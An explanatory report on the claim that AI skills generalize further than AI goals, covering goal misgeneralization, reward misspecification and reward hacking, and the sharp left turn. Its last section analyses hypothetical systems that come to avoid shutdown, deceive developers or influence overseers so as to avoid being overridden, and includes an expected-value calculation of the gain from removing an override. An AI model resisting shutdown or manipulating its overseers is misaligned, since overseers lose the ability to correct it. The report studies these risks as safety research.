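# Do AI systems' skills generalize further than their goals?

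## What the claim says and the terms it uses

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still skilfully reached the end of the level but mostly ran past the coin.

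Some AI researchers expect this pattern to hold for trained systems in general, including far more powerful ones. They think that in situations unlike those of its training, a system's ability to get things done will carry over further than the goals its designers tried to give it. This report calls that view the asymmetry claim. It is usually stated as "capabilities generalize further than alignment", where alignment means that a system pursues what its designers intended. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described the possibility, and in 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicted that it would happen. Other researchers think values carry over further than skills. The dispute matters because a system that stays capable while pursuing the wrong goal can do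 harm that a merely confused system cannot.

### The terms

A machine-learning system trains in only some of the kinds of situations it will later meet. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in training and those it meets later, and situations unlike those in training are *off-distribution*. The shift can come from outside the system, as when somebody moves the coin, or from the system's own actions. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), an agent learned to chop trees in a small simulated forest. As it got better at chopping, it left hardly any trees standing, a situation it had not learned to handle.

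*Competence* (most of the literature says "capabilities") is the ability to bring about outcomes across varied situations, whatever the outcomes are. A locksmith and a burglar may be equally competent at opening locks. Shah and colleagues provisionally define a neural network as capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch, to do it well. The tuning could be a better prompt or brief retraining. By this definition, a system can be capable of things it never does unprompted.

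The *intended goal* is what the designers wanted the system to bring about. The *behavioural goal* is the goal that best explains what the system actually does. A *proxy* is something that correlates with the intended goal in training but may not do so later. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate these terms with an invented example. An agent learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward for reaching the door, and every door in its training happens to be red. Reaching the door and reaching something red therefore earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a blue door, in which case its behavioural goal matches the intended one. Or it may find its way just as skilfully to a red object, in which case its behavioural goal is the proxy.

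Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioural goal as the objective that a perfect version of *inverse reinforcement learning* would recover. This technique works backwards from behaviour to the reward the behaviour seems to maximize. The definition is deliberately modest because talk of a machine's goals makes some readers uneasy. They point out that by this standard even a bottle cap has a behavioural goal, which is to behave like a bottle cap. The concept is useful only when the goal lets an observer predict what the system will do next, and researchers have devised formal tests to distinguish such cases from ones like the bottle cap.

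Hubinger and colleagues focused mainly on a narrower case, in which a trained network itself searches through possible actions or plans and ranks them by a criterion stored inside it. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Later work dropped these requirements. Shah and colleagues call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as doing well at that goal. They do not require the model to represent the goal internally or to want to reach it. Several goals can fit the same behaviour, so any statement about a model's behavioural goal is a hypothesis that its behaviour in other situations may disprove.

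### What can happen off-distribution

A system is robust to the degree that it keeps working when conditions change. Researchers usually treat robustness as one quantity, but *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019), a short note that grew out of the work with Hubinger, proposes two axes, one for competence and one for the goal. A system can be robust or not on each axis, which gives four outcomes.

| | Goal kept | Goal lost |
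|---|---|---|
| Competence kept | A maze agent reaches its target wherever the target lies. | A maze agent goes reliably to the spot where the target lay in training. |
| Competence lost | A robot still scores its plans by the right criterion, but its search finds no good plan in a new setting. | An agent whose view of the world is upside down gets stuck, and no goal makes sense of what it does. |

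The top right cell is *goal misgeneralization*, in which the system stays competent outside its training distribution but pursues an unintended goal, even though the training signal was correct. The bottom row is *capability failure*, in which the system stops acting competently towards any goal.

The two bottom cells are much harder to tell apart than they look in the table. An observer infers a behavioural goal from competent behaviour, so once the competence is gone there is little to infer it from. The robot is an exception because its designers wrote the criterion into it by hand and can check that it is still there. The robot example comes from a commenter on Mikulik's note, who conceded that a determined sceptic could redescribe even this failure as a change of goal, but thought that would be going too far. The commenter argued that in practice a bit of retraining or prompting often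 shows whether a system failed because it was unable to do the task or because it had a different aim.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that shows both kinds of failure. In a simulated three-dimensional world, the agent must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. During training, a partner program often visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. If the experimenters flip the agent's view vertically, it gets stuck near the top of the map and does nothing coherent. If they instead replace the partner with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigates the obstacles as well as before but follows the anti-expert and incurs repeated penalties. It does this even though it receives its own past reward as an input. An agent with the intended goal would have followed the anti-expert at first, then started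 to explore for itself after being penalised.

The distinction matters because the agent that skilfully follows the anti-expert runs up a large negative total reward, while an agent that does nothing or acts at random usually ends with 0 or 1. Langosco and colleagues argue more generally that an agent that capably pursues a wrong objective can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while the only risk from incompetence is accidents. Accidents can still be grave if the system controls something dangerous. Mikulik concludes that for some systems, people should prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong objective.

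Making a system more capable can therefore make it more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent with two learned parts: one predicts the results of each action, and the other scores those results. If the scoring part is systematically biased, better predictions help the agent plan more effectively towards the wrong goal. The usual remedy for poor generalization, improving the system's model of the world, would then increase the harm.

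Published definitions of goal misgeneralization differ on one detail. Langosco and colleagues say it occurs when an agent earns a low reward in the new environment because it acts capably towards some other reward. Shah and colleagues also require that the system still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. If an agent runs to the wrong place because it can no longer reach the right one, they would call that a loss of capability. The stricter definition suits the asymmetry claim better, since the claim concerns systems that could have done what their designers wanted.

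### A wrong goal from a right signal

Systems also pursue unwanted goals for a more familiar reason: they were rewarded for it. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress around the course. They assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could score highly without completing the course. DeepMind (2020) explains that the points had changed the optimal policy to going in circles and hitting the same blocks over and over.

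This is *reward misspecification*, in which the training signal itself rewards something the designers did not want. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, was rewarded only for getting the coin, so every reward it received was correct. But in every training level, "get the coin" and "run to the end" earned the same score. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two cases by how well the agent scores on the reward its designers wrote. The boat scores highly, while the CoinRun agent scores poorly once the coin has moved. Shah and colleagues call the feedback incorrect in the boat's case and underspecified in the CoinRun agent's.

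Researchers often draw the same distinction using terms that Hubinger and colleagues introduced. *Outer alignment* is the match between what the programmers intend and the objective they write down. *Inner alignment* is the match between that written objective and the one the trained system ends up with. The boat is a failure of outer alignment, and the CoinRun agent is a failure of inner alignment, at least in the looser sense that has since become common, which applies whether or not the agent conducts a search internally.

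Outsiders often cannot tell which class a real failure belongs to, because they do not know what the training signal was. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but that still gave detailed advice on how to rob a grocery store. If the training contained few harmful questions, then "give an informative answer" was a proxy that had worked well enough until then, and the case is goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its human raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred answers like this one, in which case the model did what its feedback rewarded. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters had been inconsistent. Shah and colleagues did not settle which class the case belongs to.

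Only failures of the CoinRun type are direct evidence for the asymmetry claim. If an agent accurately learns a bad reward and keeps pursuing it in new environments, its goal has generalized well.

### How strong a claim

The slogan covers statements of different strength. The weakest is that a system's skills *can* generalize when its goal does not. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only this when they warned of a system whose "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not". One clear example, such as the CoinRun agent, is enough to establish this, but it doesn't show how often such cases occur. Shah and colleagues say that they designed many of their examples to display goal misgeneralization, and that these therefore reveal little about how likely it is in practice.

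Soares makes a much stronger claim in *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), that alignment fails while capabilities generalize, "at least by default and in predictable practice". "By default" here means without a technical solution that nobody has yet. He argues that many different kinds of training push a system towards the same general skills of accurate thinking, while nothing of similar strength pushes its objectives towards the ones its makers prefer. This claim needs evidence about what ordinary training usually produces, or an argument about how training works, because a few striking cases can't settle it.

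Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, attaches a condition to the claim in item 21: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." The next item changes the condition to "once they start to generalize at all". The second wording already covers game-playing agents and present-day language models, while the first covers only systems that master fields they never trained on. For both Yudkowsky and Soares, the only example of such a system so far is the human species, which natural selection shaped for reproduction and which went on to invent contraception. Soares's own summary has a similar condition in brackets, so his version is probably best read as "by default, once capabilities generalize very well".

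The condition makes the claim harder to test, as Soares acknowledges. He says a language model's skill at answering moral questions would be little evidence either way, because he expects systems to do well on such measures before the critical point and fail after it. He grants that sceptics are therefore likely to stay sceptical until it is too late, and calls this inconvenient. He says a technical understanding of intelligence might change his mind, or perhaps seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without such a failure. By the same reasoning, though, bad behaviour in a limited system such as a CoinRun agent should be only weak evidence for the claim.

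The word "further" means that goals may carry over to some extent, but competence carries over more. Comparing them requires some common measure of distance, and Mikulik admitted that there was no obvious way to tie his two axes to measurable quantities.

### Whether the change would be sudden

Soares's essay also introduced the phrase "sharp left turn" to the debate. He guesses that a team will eventually build an AI that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that "in the same stroke" its alignment will turn out to be shallow. The system would not have to rewrite itself to become smarter, he notes, since humans surpassed the other animals without doing so.

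The sharp left turn scenario includes a claim about speed that the asymmetry claim does not need. Skills could come to generalize further than goals gradually, over several generations of systems, and capability could also rise suddenly without the goals failing. Yudkowsky lists rapid capability gains as a separate item, which he calls likely. In *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1*, Krakovna, Varma and colleagues (2022) identified three main claims in the scenario: capabilities will generalize to many domains, alignment techniques that used to work will fail in the process, and people will be unable to intervene. They list an abrupt transition as an optional claim that raises the level of risk.

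Speed mostly affects the chance to notice and correct the problem. If goals drift gradually, developers may see it in weaker systems and retrain them. Krakovna and colleagues also allow for a slower failure, in which people notice the problem but cannot make progress on alignment in time. Steven Byrnes, who works on both AI safety and neuroscience, takes a similar view. He would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, lasting perhaps a couple of years, and he expects people to waste the time. His review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), treats the turn, the analogy with evolution and the asymmetry as three separate matters.

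## Why competence is expected to carry over to new situations

The asymmetry claim makes one prediction about skills and another about goals. The prediction about skills needs its own defence because machine-learning systems often do badly on inputs unlike their training data, and a system that fails at everything outside its training cannot competently pursue a wrong goal there. People who expect skills to carry over offer five main arguments. These overlap, but any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

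### One skill behind many tasks

Soares starts from what different tasks have in common. An agent that learns to win video games and an agent that learns to write software both do better if they form accurate beliefs, plan ahead and notice their mistakes. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many different training tasks reward the same ways of thinking accurately and usefully.
2. A simple logical structure underlies those ways of thinking, so a learner that picks them up on some tasks can use them on others.
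3. Training on varied tasks therefore pushes a system towards one general skill, which also works on tasks outside the training.

Soares compares the structure behind general skill to the laws of arithmetic. The same rules predict each person's share whether people pool and divide apples or coins. He describes general skill as an "attractor well", which systems slide towards from many starting points, as marbles roll to the bottom of a bowl. He says natural selection reached it without understanding or foresight. These general lessons don't determine what a system will use its skill for.

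In *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post written at Goodfire AI in August 2026, Lucius Bushnaq, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, argues that even badly designed training can build general ability. His reason is that general ability improves a system's score on almost any task. If designers want a model to memorize weather data but feed it the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, it will know little about the weather, but it will still know more than it did before. Even a model that cheats an automatic checker may need ingenuity and persistence to do it.

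Some experiments suggest that training on varied tasks produces more general skills. *RLVE* (2025) describes 400 hand-built training environments that generate problems and check answers automatically. Training a small language model on all 400 together raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its original training raised the score by only 0.49 points, despite using more than three times as much computing power. Variety seems to have mattered more than the amount of training, although the new method also adjusted the difficulty of the problems as the model improved, which may explain part of the gain. The improvement was modest, and all six benchmarks tested reasoning, so the result only shows transfer between related skills.

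*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent must have learned an accurate model of how its environment responds to actions if it can reach a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals while staying within a fixed margin of the best possible performance. The proof also gives a procedure for recovering this model from the agent's choices, with an error that shrinks as the agent gets better or masters more complex goals. So agents that are good at many things in the same environment must share a good deal of knowledge. But the theorem assumes an agent that is already competent in a given environment. It doesn't show that ordinary training will produce one, or that a model of one environment will help in another.

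### Short descriptions

Many solutions usually fit the same training data. A learning method's tendency to arrive at some of them rather than others is its *inductive bias*, and researchers commonly think that neural networks are biased towards simple solutions. One way to measure a solution's simplicity is its description length, the length of the shortest set of instructions that fully specifies it.

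The argument from description length has three premises. The rules of good reasoning are short, since a few principles for updating beliefs and choosing actions apply to many kinds of problems. The laws that govern the world are fairly simple, so a compact body of knowledge can predict a great deal. And training favours solutions with short descriptions. If all three are true, a learner should find good approximations of general reasoning, and of how the world works, before it finds a long list of special cases that fits the same data.

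Yudkowsky supports the premise about reasoning by arguing that a "relatively simple core structure" explains why complicated thinking machines work, and that this is why general intelligence exists instead of many unrelated special-purpose solutions. Elsewhere in his list, he says that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but can't drive blue ones, because every method of driving red cars also works on blue cars. This is an easy case, though, because colour makes no difference to driving. Moving from cars to aircraft would be a better test.

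Critics object that a short description may be useless in practice. A few lines can describe a perfect chess player, which searches every possible continuation to the end of the game and picks the move that guarantees the best result. No computer could finish that search, so real players, human and machine, rely on a large store of learned patterns. The same may be true of practical intelligence in general. If ideal reasoning takes too much computation, the systems that work may be bundles of shortcuts with no simple core, and perhaps no clean division between their goals and their methods of pursuing them. Shortcuts suit the problems that produced them, and a new field may need new ones. Critics also point out that some valuable abilities do not involve pursuing goals in the wider world. A physics simulator or chip-design program could be excellent at its job without its skill spreading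 to other tasks.

This objection shows that training won't necessarily find good reasoning just because good reasoning has a short description. Bundles of shortcuts could still transfer, since a big enough bundle may cover many new situations. Soares concedes that humans are not close to ideal reasoners, but points out that they still beat chimpanzees at an enormous variety of tasks.

The disagreement is then about how far gains in one kind of task spread to others. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports training a language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on some tasks within a category of reasoning and testing it on other tasks from the same category. The model improved in every category tested, although the researchers attribute part of the fast early improvement to its learning the required answer format. Both sides can accept this result, because similar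 tasks may share a general skill or only shortcuts. Telling these explanations apart would require testing for transfer between distant fields.

### Feedback from the world

In his best-known argument for the asymmetry, Yudkowsky writes that when a system has a false belief, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". A faulty way of forming beliefs also produces bad predictions, and gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its errors, then alters whatever produced them. Soares expects some corrections to last. For example, he thinks that if developers train a system out of persuading itself that bad situations are unlikely, that lesson will survive a leap in capability.

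The first premise is that false beliefs and bad plans lead to worse results in every field, whatever people want the system to do. The second is that questions such as "what is the environment really like?" have something close to a single right answer, so corrections from different fields move the system's beliefs in the same direction. It follows that training should keep making the system's beliefs and planning more accurate, and that this accuracy should still be useful in new fields, because they belong to the same world.

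Yudkowsky also argues that the most valuable systems would have to generalize. Developers could not go through a million failed attempts at building advanced nanotechnology, so a system that succeeded would have had to learn the necessary skills elsewhere. This is a good reason to think that developers will look for systems whose skills transfer, but it is not evidence that they will succeed.

The main weakness of the argument is that feedback from the world often comes late or not at all. In his review, Byrnes attributes this objection to an imagined cynic, who lists moral philosophy, economics, military strategy, law and running a business as fields with little hard feedback and, in the cynic's view, no appreciable progress in fifty years. The exceptions come when feedback does arrive, as when armies abandon an old strategy after several catastrophic defeats or badly run companies go bankrupt.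 By this reasoning, an AI system that learned from quick, clear feedback could be superb at programming but mediocre at politics.

Byrnes thinks this contains some truth but goes much too far. People can also judge ideas by whether they make sense and fit what is already known, an ability he calls discernment. Mathematicians built their subject without software to check their proofs, and their sense of which ideas are plausible improves with practice even without outside confirmation. Some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, so data can't be the only thing limiting progress.

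Mathematics is the example that best supports this reply, because a proof is correct if each step follows from the earlier ones, whereas in politics several incompatible stories may all be internally consistent. Byrnes similarly argues in a footnote that bad ideas in philosophy survive because no decisive evidence can discredit them, and that the people who hold them can hire others like themselves. Discernment may therefore let competence grow in fields with slow feedback, but there is little reason to expect it to grow as fast or as reliably there.

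Language models offer a partial test of this expectation, because developers train them with two kinds of feedback. In reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, a rule-based program checks each answer, which suits mathematics and code. In reinforcement learning from *human feedback*, a second model, trained to predict people's preferences, scores each answer. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared the two on several base models, keeping the optimizer and the number of training prompts fixed. Verifiable rewards improved reasoning, but their gains in open-ended conversation levelled off far below those from human feedback. Human feedback on open-ended prompts also brought large gains in reasoning and coding.

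This counts against the feedback argument, because the strictest signal produced skills that spread less widely than those produced by a softer signal based on human judgement. It does not clearly refute the argument, because conversation is a poor measure of pure competence. A high score probably depends partly on knowing what people like, which verifiable rewards do not teach.

*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), by a group at Tencent, describes an attempt to combine the two kinds of reward. The group reports better results on reasoning and on more general tasks, but had to add a safeguard against *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scorer. Where no rule-based check exists, the feedback can be wrong, so a rising score is weaker evidence of rising skill.

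### Errors that a system can find for itself

Bushnaq's self-correction argument moves from training to what happens afterwards. It can be laid out like this:

1. A capable system that is trying to achieve something tends to notice when its methods are not working.
2. A flaw in its skills makes its methods fail, so the system has a reason to find the flaw and fix it.
3. A flaw in its goals causes no such failure, because the system judges success by the goals it has.
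4. Small flaws in skill therefore tend to disappear with use, while small flaws in goals tend to remain.

His example of a flaw in skill is a model whose training data happened to contain many logarithm problems with answers beginning with the digit 2. The model learns a sound general method for calculating logarithms, which it needs to get the other digits right, but it also picks up the habit of writing 2 first. Later it writes a program to model a suspension bridge in a storm, and the habit makes one of the numbers wrong. Perhaps the number contradicts another result, or the code that depends on it won't run, or the simulated bridge behaves absurdly. The model traces the problem to the logarithm and redoes the calculation without the habit, with no help from its trainers. It needed the right number for its own purposes, and would have needed it for almost any other purpose.

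The matching flaw in goals comes from training meant to make a model nice. Suppose the people who rate its answers slightly favour flattery. The model might come to value *seeming* nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. It may well notice this, but the flaw doesn't cause errors in its calculations or make anything else fail. The model can only use its existing desires to decide whether to change. It might drop the flattery, but it might equally drop the niceness or merge the two into some new trait. A model that wanted to have the values its trainers intended would have a reason to correct the flaw, but Bushnaq replies that the trainers would first have to instil that desire cleanly enough to override the others.

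The two examples do differ, but the difference depends on the choice of error. The mistake about logarithms shows up within minutes, and the model already has a correct method to fall back on. Bushnaq allows for the second point when he says that the flaws must not be so large that the model can't think clearly enough to see them, but quick feedback matters just as much. Suppose the model instead had a mistaken belief about how voters react to a new tax. No code would fail, and by the time an election exposed the mistake, there would be dozens of other explanations for the result. That mistake could last almost as long as the taste for flattery.

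A correction also has to last from one job to the next. If the model fixes the logarithm but stores nothing from the experience, it will begin the next job with the same habit.

### Generating, selecting and accumulating ideas

In Byrnes's account, open-ended progress requires this kind of retention. Something must generate new ideas or variations, something must select the ones that work, and the successes must accumulate so that later ones can build on them. Biological evolution and science both work this way. He says that a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with paper and pens would come out knowing more mathematics, without having received any new data.

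In January 2025, Byrnes judged that publicly available AI models did not combine the three ingredients to any significant degree, though he noted that he might already be out of date. The models could generate ideas and often judge them sensibly, but they kept what they worked out only while processing the current text, unless developers trained them again. He expects later systems to have all three ingredients in every field, because humans do.

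Human competence carried over to new situations mostly through the ability to find things out. People 100,000 years ago had roughly the same brains as people today, and they made stone tools. Yudkowsky and Soares correctly note that natural selection never prepared anyone for the Moon landings, but getting from stone tools to rockets took generations of people trying things, often failing, and passing on what worked. Byrnes argues that the ability to find things out works in any orderly universe, and that the same scientific method served seventeenth-century physics and twenty-first-century biotechnology.

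A competent agent creates its own distribution shift. Each discovery gives it new options, and some lead to situations that its training never included. Non-human animals do this slowly and on a small scale, for instance when a species digs so many holes that it changes the soil it lives in. Humans have done it far faster, with inventions such as video games and ice cream. Designers therefore could not keep such an agent in familiar conditions just by keeping its surroundings the same, since it would change them or learn to do new things in them.

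The process depends on reliable selection. Without it, Byrnes warns, an AI system can produce more and more nonsense, and he gives the example of misleading AI-generated images that flooded search results. In a field where feedback is slow and the system's own judgement is poor, it could accumulate mistakes as readily as knowledge.

### What would show that competence does not transfer

Evidence would count heavily against a common core if systems skilled in many fields needed almost as much training to learn a new one as a system starting from nothing, and this kept happening as developers widened the range of training tasks. Gains that kept growing in fields close to the training but stayed near zero in distant ones would also count heavily against it. A poor first attempt in a new field would not be enough, since a little tuning may bring out an ability that the system already has.

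Researchers could test self-correction by planting something like the logarithm habit in a model and giving it work in which the error causes visible failures. If the model had a sound method available and still could not find the fault, that would count against the self-correction argument even under favourable conditions. For fields with slow feedback, researchers could record successive models' predictions about policy or business decisions and score them once the results are known. If those scores stayed flat while scores in mathematics and programming rose, that would suggest that skill built on quick feedback does not carry over to fields where feedback is slow. For agents that run for a long time and keep what they learn, it would count against the argument if their accumulated knowledge became less accurate as it grew.

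In each of these tests, researchers would also have to rule out goal misgeneralization, since an agent that fails at its designers' task may be competently pursuing a different goal.

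## Why training can leave an agent's goal open

Seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level earned the same reward throughout the CoinRun agent's training, so more training on the same levels would not have separated the two goals. Whenever two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, the reward does not favor either one. The reward *underdetermines* the goal, much as a few points on a graph fit many different curves.

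Supporters of the asymmetry claim rely heavily on this point. It is correct, but it also applies to skills, so it isn't enough to show that goals generalize less far than skills do.

### Two goals, one reward

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the point formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They ask how developers could train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, but one of their results applies to any kind of goal.

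In their model, an agent takes in a situation, defined as a probability distribution over the states the environment could be in, and returns a policy, which is a way of choosing actions. A policy is optimal for an objective if no other policy has a higher expected score on it. An agent is *robustly capable* across a set of situations if the policy it returns is optimal in each one.

Let S be the set of training situations, U the objective that training rewards, and V some other objective. Two definitions connect them:

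- The training environment is *ambiguous* between U and V if, in every situation in S, the policies that are optimal for U are exactly those that are optimal for V.
- V *substantially diverges* from U if there is some possible situation in which every policy that is optimal for V does very badly on U.

In CoinRun, U is getting the coin and V is reaching the end of the level. The environment is ambiguous between these goals as long as the coin is at the end, but they call for different behavior when the coin is somewhere else.

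Lemma 1 of the paper concerns a training method that might produce any agent that is robustly capable on S with respect to U. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V, the method might produce an agent that shows goal misgeneralization. The proof uses an agent whose policy is optimal for V in every possible situation. Because of the ambiguity, this policy is also optimal for U on S, so the agent does perfectly in training and the method might produce it. But in some situation outside S where the two objectives diverge, the agent does very badly on U while still doing perfectly on V.

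The proof requires only that every policy that is optimal for V in training is also optimal for U. The reverse need not hold. Suppose the designers want the agent to get the coin by any route, and the agent wants to get it without ever leaving the ground. If every training level has a route along the ground, the agent can fully achieve both goals by taking it, even though the designers would be just as satisfied with many other routes.

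The lemma shows that a wrong goal is possible but not how likely it is, so the result is weaker than "impossibility" in the title may suggest. Friedl and colleagues assume that, for all the developers know, training could produce any agent that does perfectly on S. But a real learning method has inductive biases, which might reliably lead it to the coin-seeking agent even though an end-seeking one would score just as well.

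Friedl and colleagues then apply it to honesty. Suppose developers use a human engineer's labels to train a system to judge whether code is correct, and every training label is right. A system that says whether the code is correct and one that says what the engineer would say then earn the same reward. The two would give different answers on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find. If the training method doesn't favor any of the agents that do perfectly in training over the others, nobody can be certain that it will produce the honest one.

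The outcome is worse if the engineer makes mistakes during training and the system can learn to predict them. Every robustly capable agent will then give the answer the engineer would give, even when it believes a different one. This is reward misspecification, and the intended goal no longer fits the training.

### What a small difference in reward is worth

Training environments are often only nearly ambiguous. An invented example shows what difference that makes. Suppose that a coin is worth 10 points and that designers move it away from the end in a fraction *e* of the levels. One agent seeks the coin and always gets it, so it averages 10 points. Another seeks the end of the level. It always gets a coin that lies there, and it picks up a moved coin by accident with probability *b*. Its average is

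10(1 − *e*) + 10*eb* = 10 − 10*e*(1 − *b*),

so the wrong goal costs it 10*e*(1 − *b*) points per level. For comparison, a third agent seeks the coin but falls into a pit, and scores nothing, in 2% of all levels. Its clumsiness costs 0.2 points. The table gives each agent's average, taking *b* as 0.4.

| Agent | Coin always at the end (*e* = 0) | Coin moved in 2% of levels (*e* = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
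| Seeks the coin and never fails | 10 | 10 |
| Seeks the end of the level | 10 | 9.88 |
| Seeks the coin but falls into a pit in 2% of levels | 9.8 | 9.8 |

When the coin never moves, the agent with the wrong goal scores better than the clumsy agent with the right one, so training doesn't push it to change its goal. If the coin is moved in one level in fifty, the wrong goal loses 0.12 points, more than half of what is lost to the pits. A learning method sensitive enough to fix the clumsiness might well correct the goal too, and in the real CoinRun experiments moving 2% of the coins was largely enough to correct it. But moving a coin only helps if the end-seeking agent then misses it. If the levels are narrow corridors and *b* is 0.9, that agent loses only 0.1 points when the coin is moved in 10% of them.

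Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They scale total rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and they call a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly at the intended goal. Because real training usually stops short of the best possible average reward, they assume it may return any policy within some tolerance of the best. If the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than this tolerance, training can return a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere, since even complete failure on those levels lowers the average reward by no more than their share.

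In the coin example, a tolerance of 2% is 0.2 points, so both the end-seeking agent and the agent that falls into pits would pass.

This theorem also concerns only what is possible, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many distinguishing levels ordinary training needed. They trained agents in simulated mazes, where a mouse looks for cheese or collects keys to open chests. In two of their three environments, agents kept pursuing the proxy unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the third, about 1% was enough. The share that worked in CoinRun therefore can't be used to predict how many distinguishing examples another system would need.

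### Skills that training never uses

An agent also loses no training reward by lacking a skill that training never exercises. Suppose that some later CoinRun levels have icy floors but no training levels do. An agent that can cope with ice and one that slides on it earn the same training reward, so the reward does not favor the agent that can cope.

A small change to the proof of Lemma 1 shows the same thing. An agent that is perfect on S and acts at random everywhere else also does perfectly in training, so a method that might produce any agent that does perfectly in training might produce this one. The result would be a capability failure. The original proof leads to goal misgeneralization because it uses an agent that stays competent everywhere. The lemma therefore assumes that skills generalize, which is half of the asymmetry claim.

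Advocates of the asymmetry claim need a further premise, which might be that new situations mostly reuse old skills. A CoinRun level with a moved coin has the same kinds of gaps and enemies as before, so the agent has already practised everything it needs, and training left open only where it should go. But this depends on the shift. If gravity changed and the coin stayed in place, the agent would have the right target but miss its jumps. Researchers who move the coin are choosing a shift that separates two goals while keeping the skills in use. The premise supports the asymmetry claim in general only if most shifts that systems meet in the wider world are of this sort. Varied training makes that more likely, since it leaves fewer skills unpractised.

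They might instead adopt Bushnaq's premise that capable agents repair flaws in their skills and have no reason to repair flaws in their goals. This premise could cover unfamiliar conditions such as the changed gravity, where an agent might learn to jump differently, but only if the agent can keep learning from its failures. Underdetermination combined with either premise gives an argument for the asymmetry, but it doesn't establish either premise.

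### The free parameter

Soares's picture of general skill as an attractor well assumes that skills are reused. But the well has "a free parameter", namely what the system is optimizing for. A good planner can plan for almost any goal, so success at many tasks shows that it plans well but doesn't determine what it will plan for elsewhere.

Soares is right that competence does not imply any particular goal, but "free" is too strong. When two goals earn clearly different rewards, training pushes against the one that earns less. The CoinRun agent did not learn to avoid coins or to stand still at the start, because either would have scored nothing.

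Training on many tasks rules out more goals. Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its systems in lots of games and simulated environments to pursue objectives that operators describe in English. A system that always ran to the right would fail at most of these. The goals that remain are those that lead to the same behaviour throughout training, such as doing what the operators mean, doing what they literally wrote, or getting a high score. These could still lead to very different behaviour in a new situation, so Soares's worry still applies, though more narrowly. How dangerous this is depends on which goals remain, and showing that several do is not enough to determine that.

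The argument also assumes that a system has a goal that could vary while its skills stay the same. If the system is a collection of shortcuts, its ability to find coins might consist largely of habits of going towards them, and there would be no separate goal for training to leave open.

### Planning and correction

Soares also gives a reason to expect some trained goals to weaken as skills improve. Developers can train a system to let them shut it down or change its instructions. But planning well involves foreseeing obstacles and getting around them, and people who might stop or redirect a system are obstacles to whatever it is currently trying to do. So as the system gets better at planning, its planning increasingly undermines the deference it was trained to show.

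In the OpenMind story, the developers train the system to let certain characters remove it from its games. After its abilities leap forward, it becomes inclined to avoid shutdown and to deceive its developers when that is useful. Soares expects a system that learns to plan properly to drop its deference, much as a person who comes to understand arithmetic drops the mistaken sums they used to believe.

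In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) calculates how much an agent expects to lose from the possibility of an override. As an invented example, suppose a system expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if nobody interferes, but sees a 5% chance that its operators will step in, which would leave it with 20. On average it can expect 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 96 units, so the possibility of an override lowers its expected result by 4. The system would gain from any action that removed this possibility and used up less than 4 units. If no such action is available, the expected loss doesn't affect what it does.

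Clark argues that this disadvantage applies to a very wide range of goals, including benevolent ones. A system that correctly aims at human welfare has a strong reason not to harm its overseers, but it may still have a reason to influence them so that they never intervene, or to make itself indispensable to them.

The argument does not hold for every agent. Clark excludes agents that are unsure of their objective or expect to make mistakes in pursuing it, because they may value an override as a correction if the overseers are reasonably good judges. He also excludes agents with incomplete preferences, which for some pairs of outcomes neither prefer one nor regard the two as equally good. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed building systems with such preferences on purpose, so that they do not resist being shut down.

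Clark summarizes two mathematical results that bear on how common the conflict would be. In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Shutting an agent down removes its options. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the analysis to agents that have learned some goal compatible with their training, and argued that such an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. On this account, the goals that training leaves open would mostly conflict with deference. But the result depends on how likely training is to produce each compatible goal, and some may be more likely than others.

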